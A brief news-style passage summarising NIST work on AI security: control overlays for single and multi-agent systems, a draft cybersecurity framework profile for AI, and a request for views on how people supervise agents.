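NIST, the US standards agency, is developing sets of security controls for particular uses of AI. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST plans controls for single agents and for groups of agents, according to its summary of the project's concept paper. Organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they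 like.

A second NIST project deals more directly with using AI for cyber defence. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft, published in December 2025, builds on NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework. The comment period has closed, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page says the comments are still under review. Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* reports that NIST has also asked for views on how people should supervise agents and when agents should escalate decisions to them.
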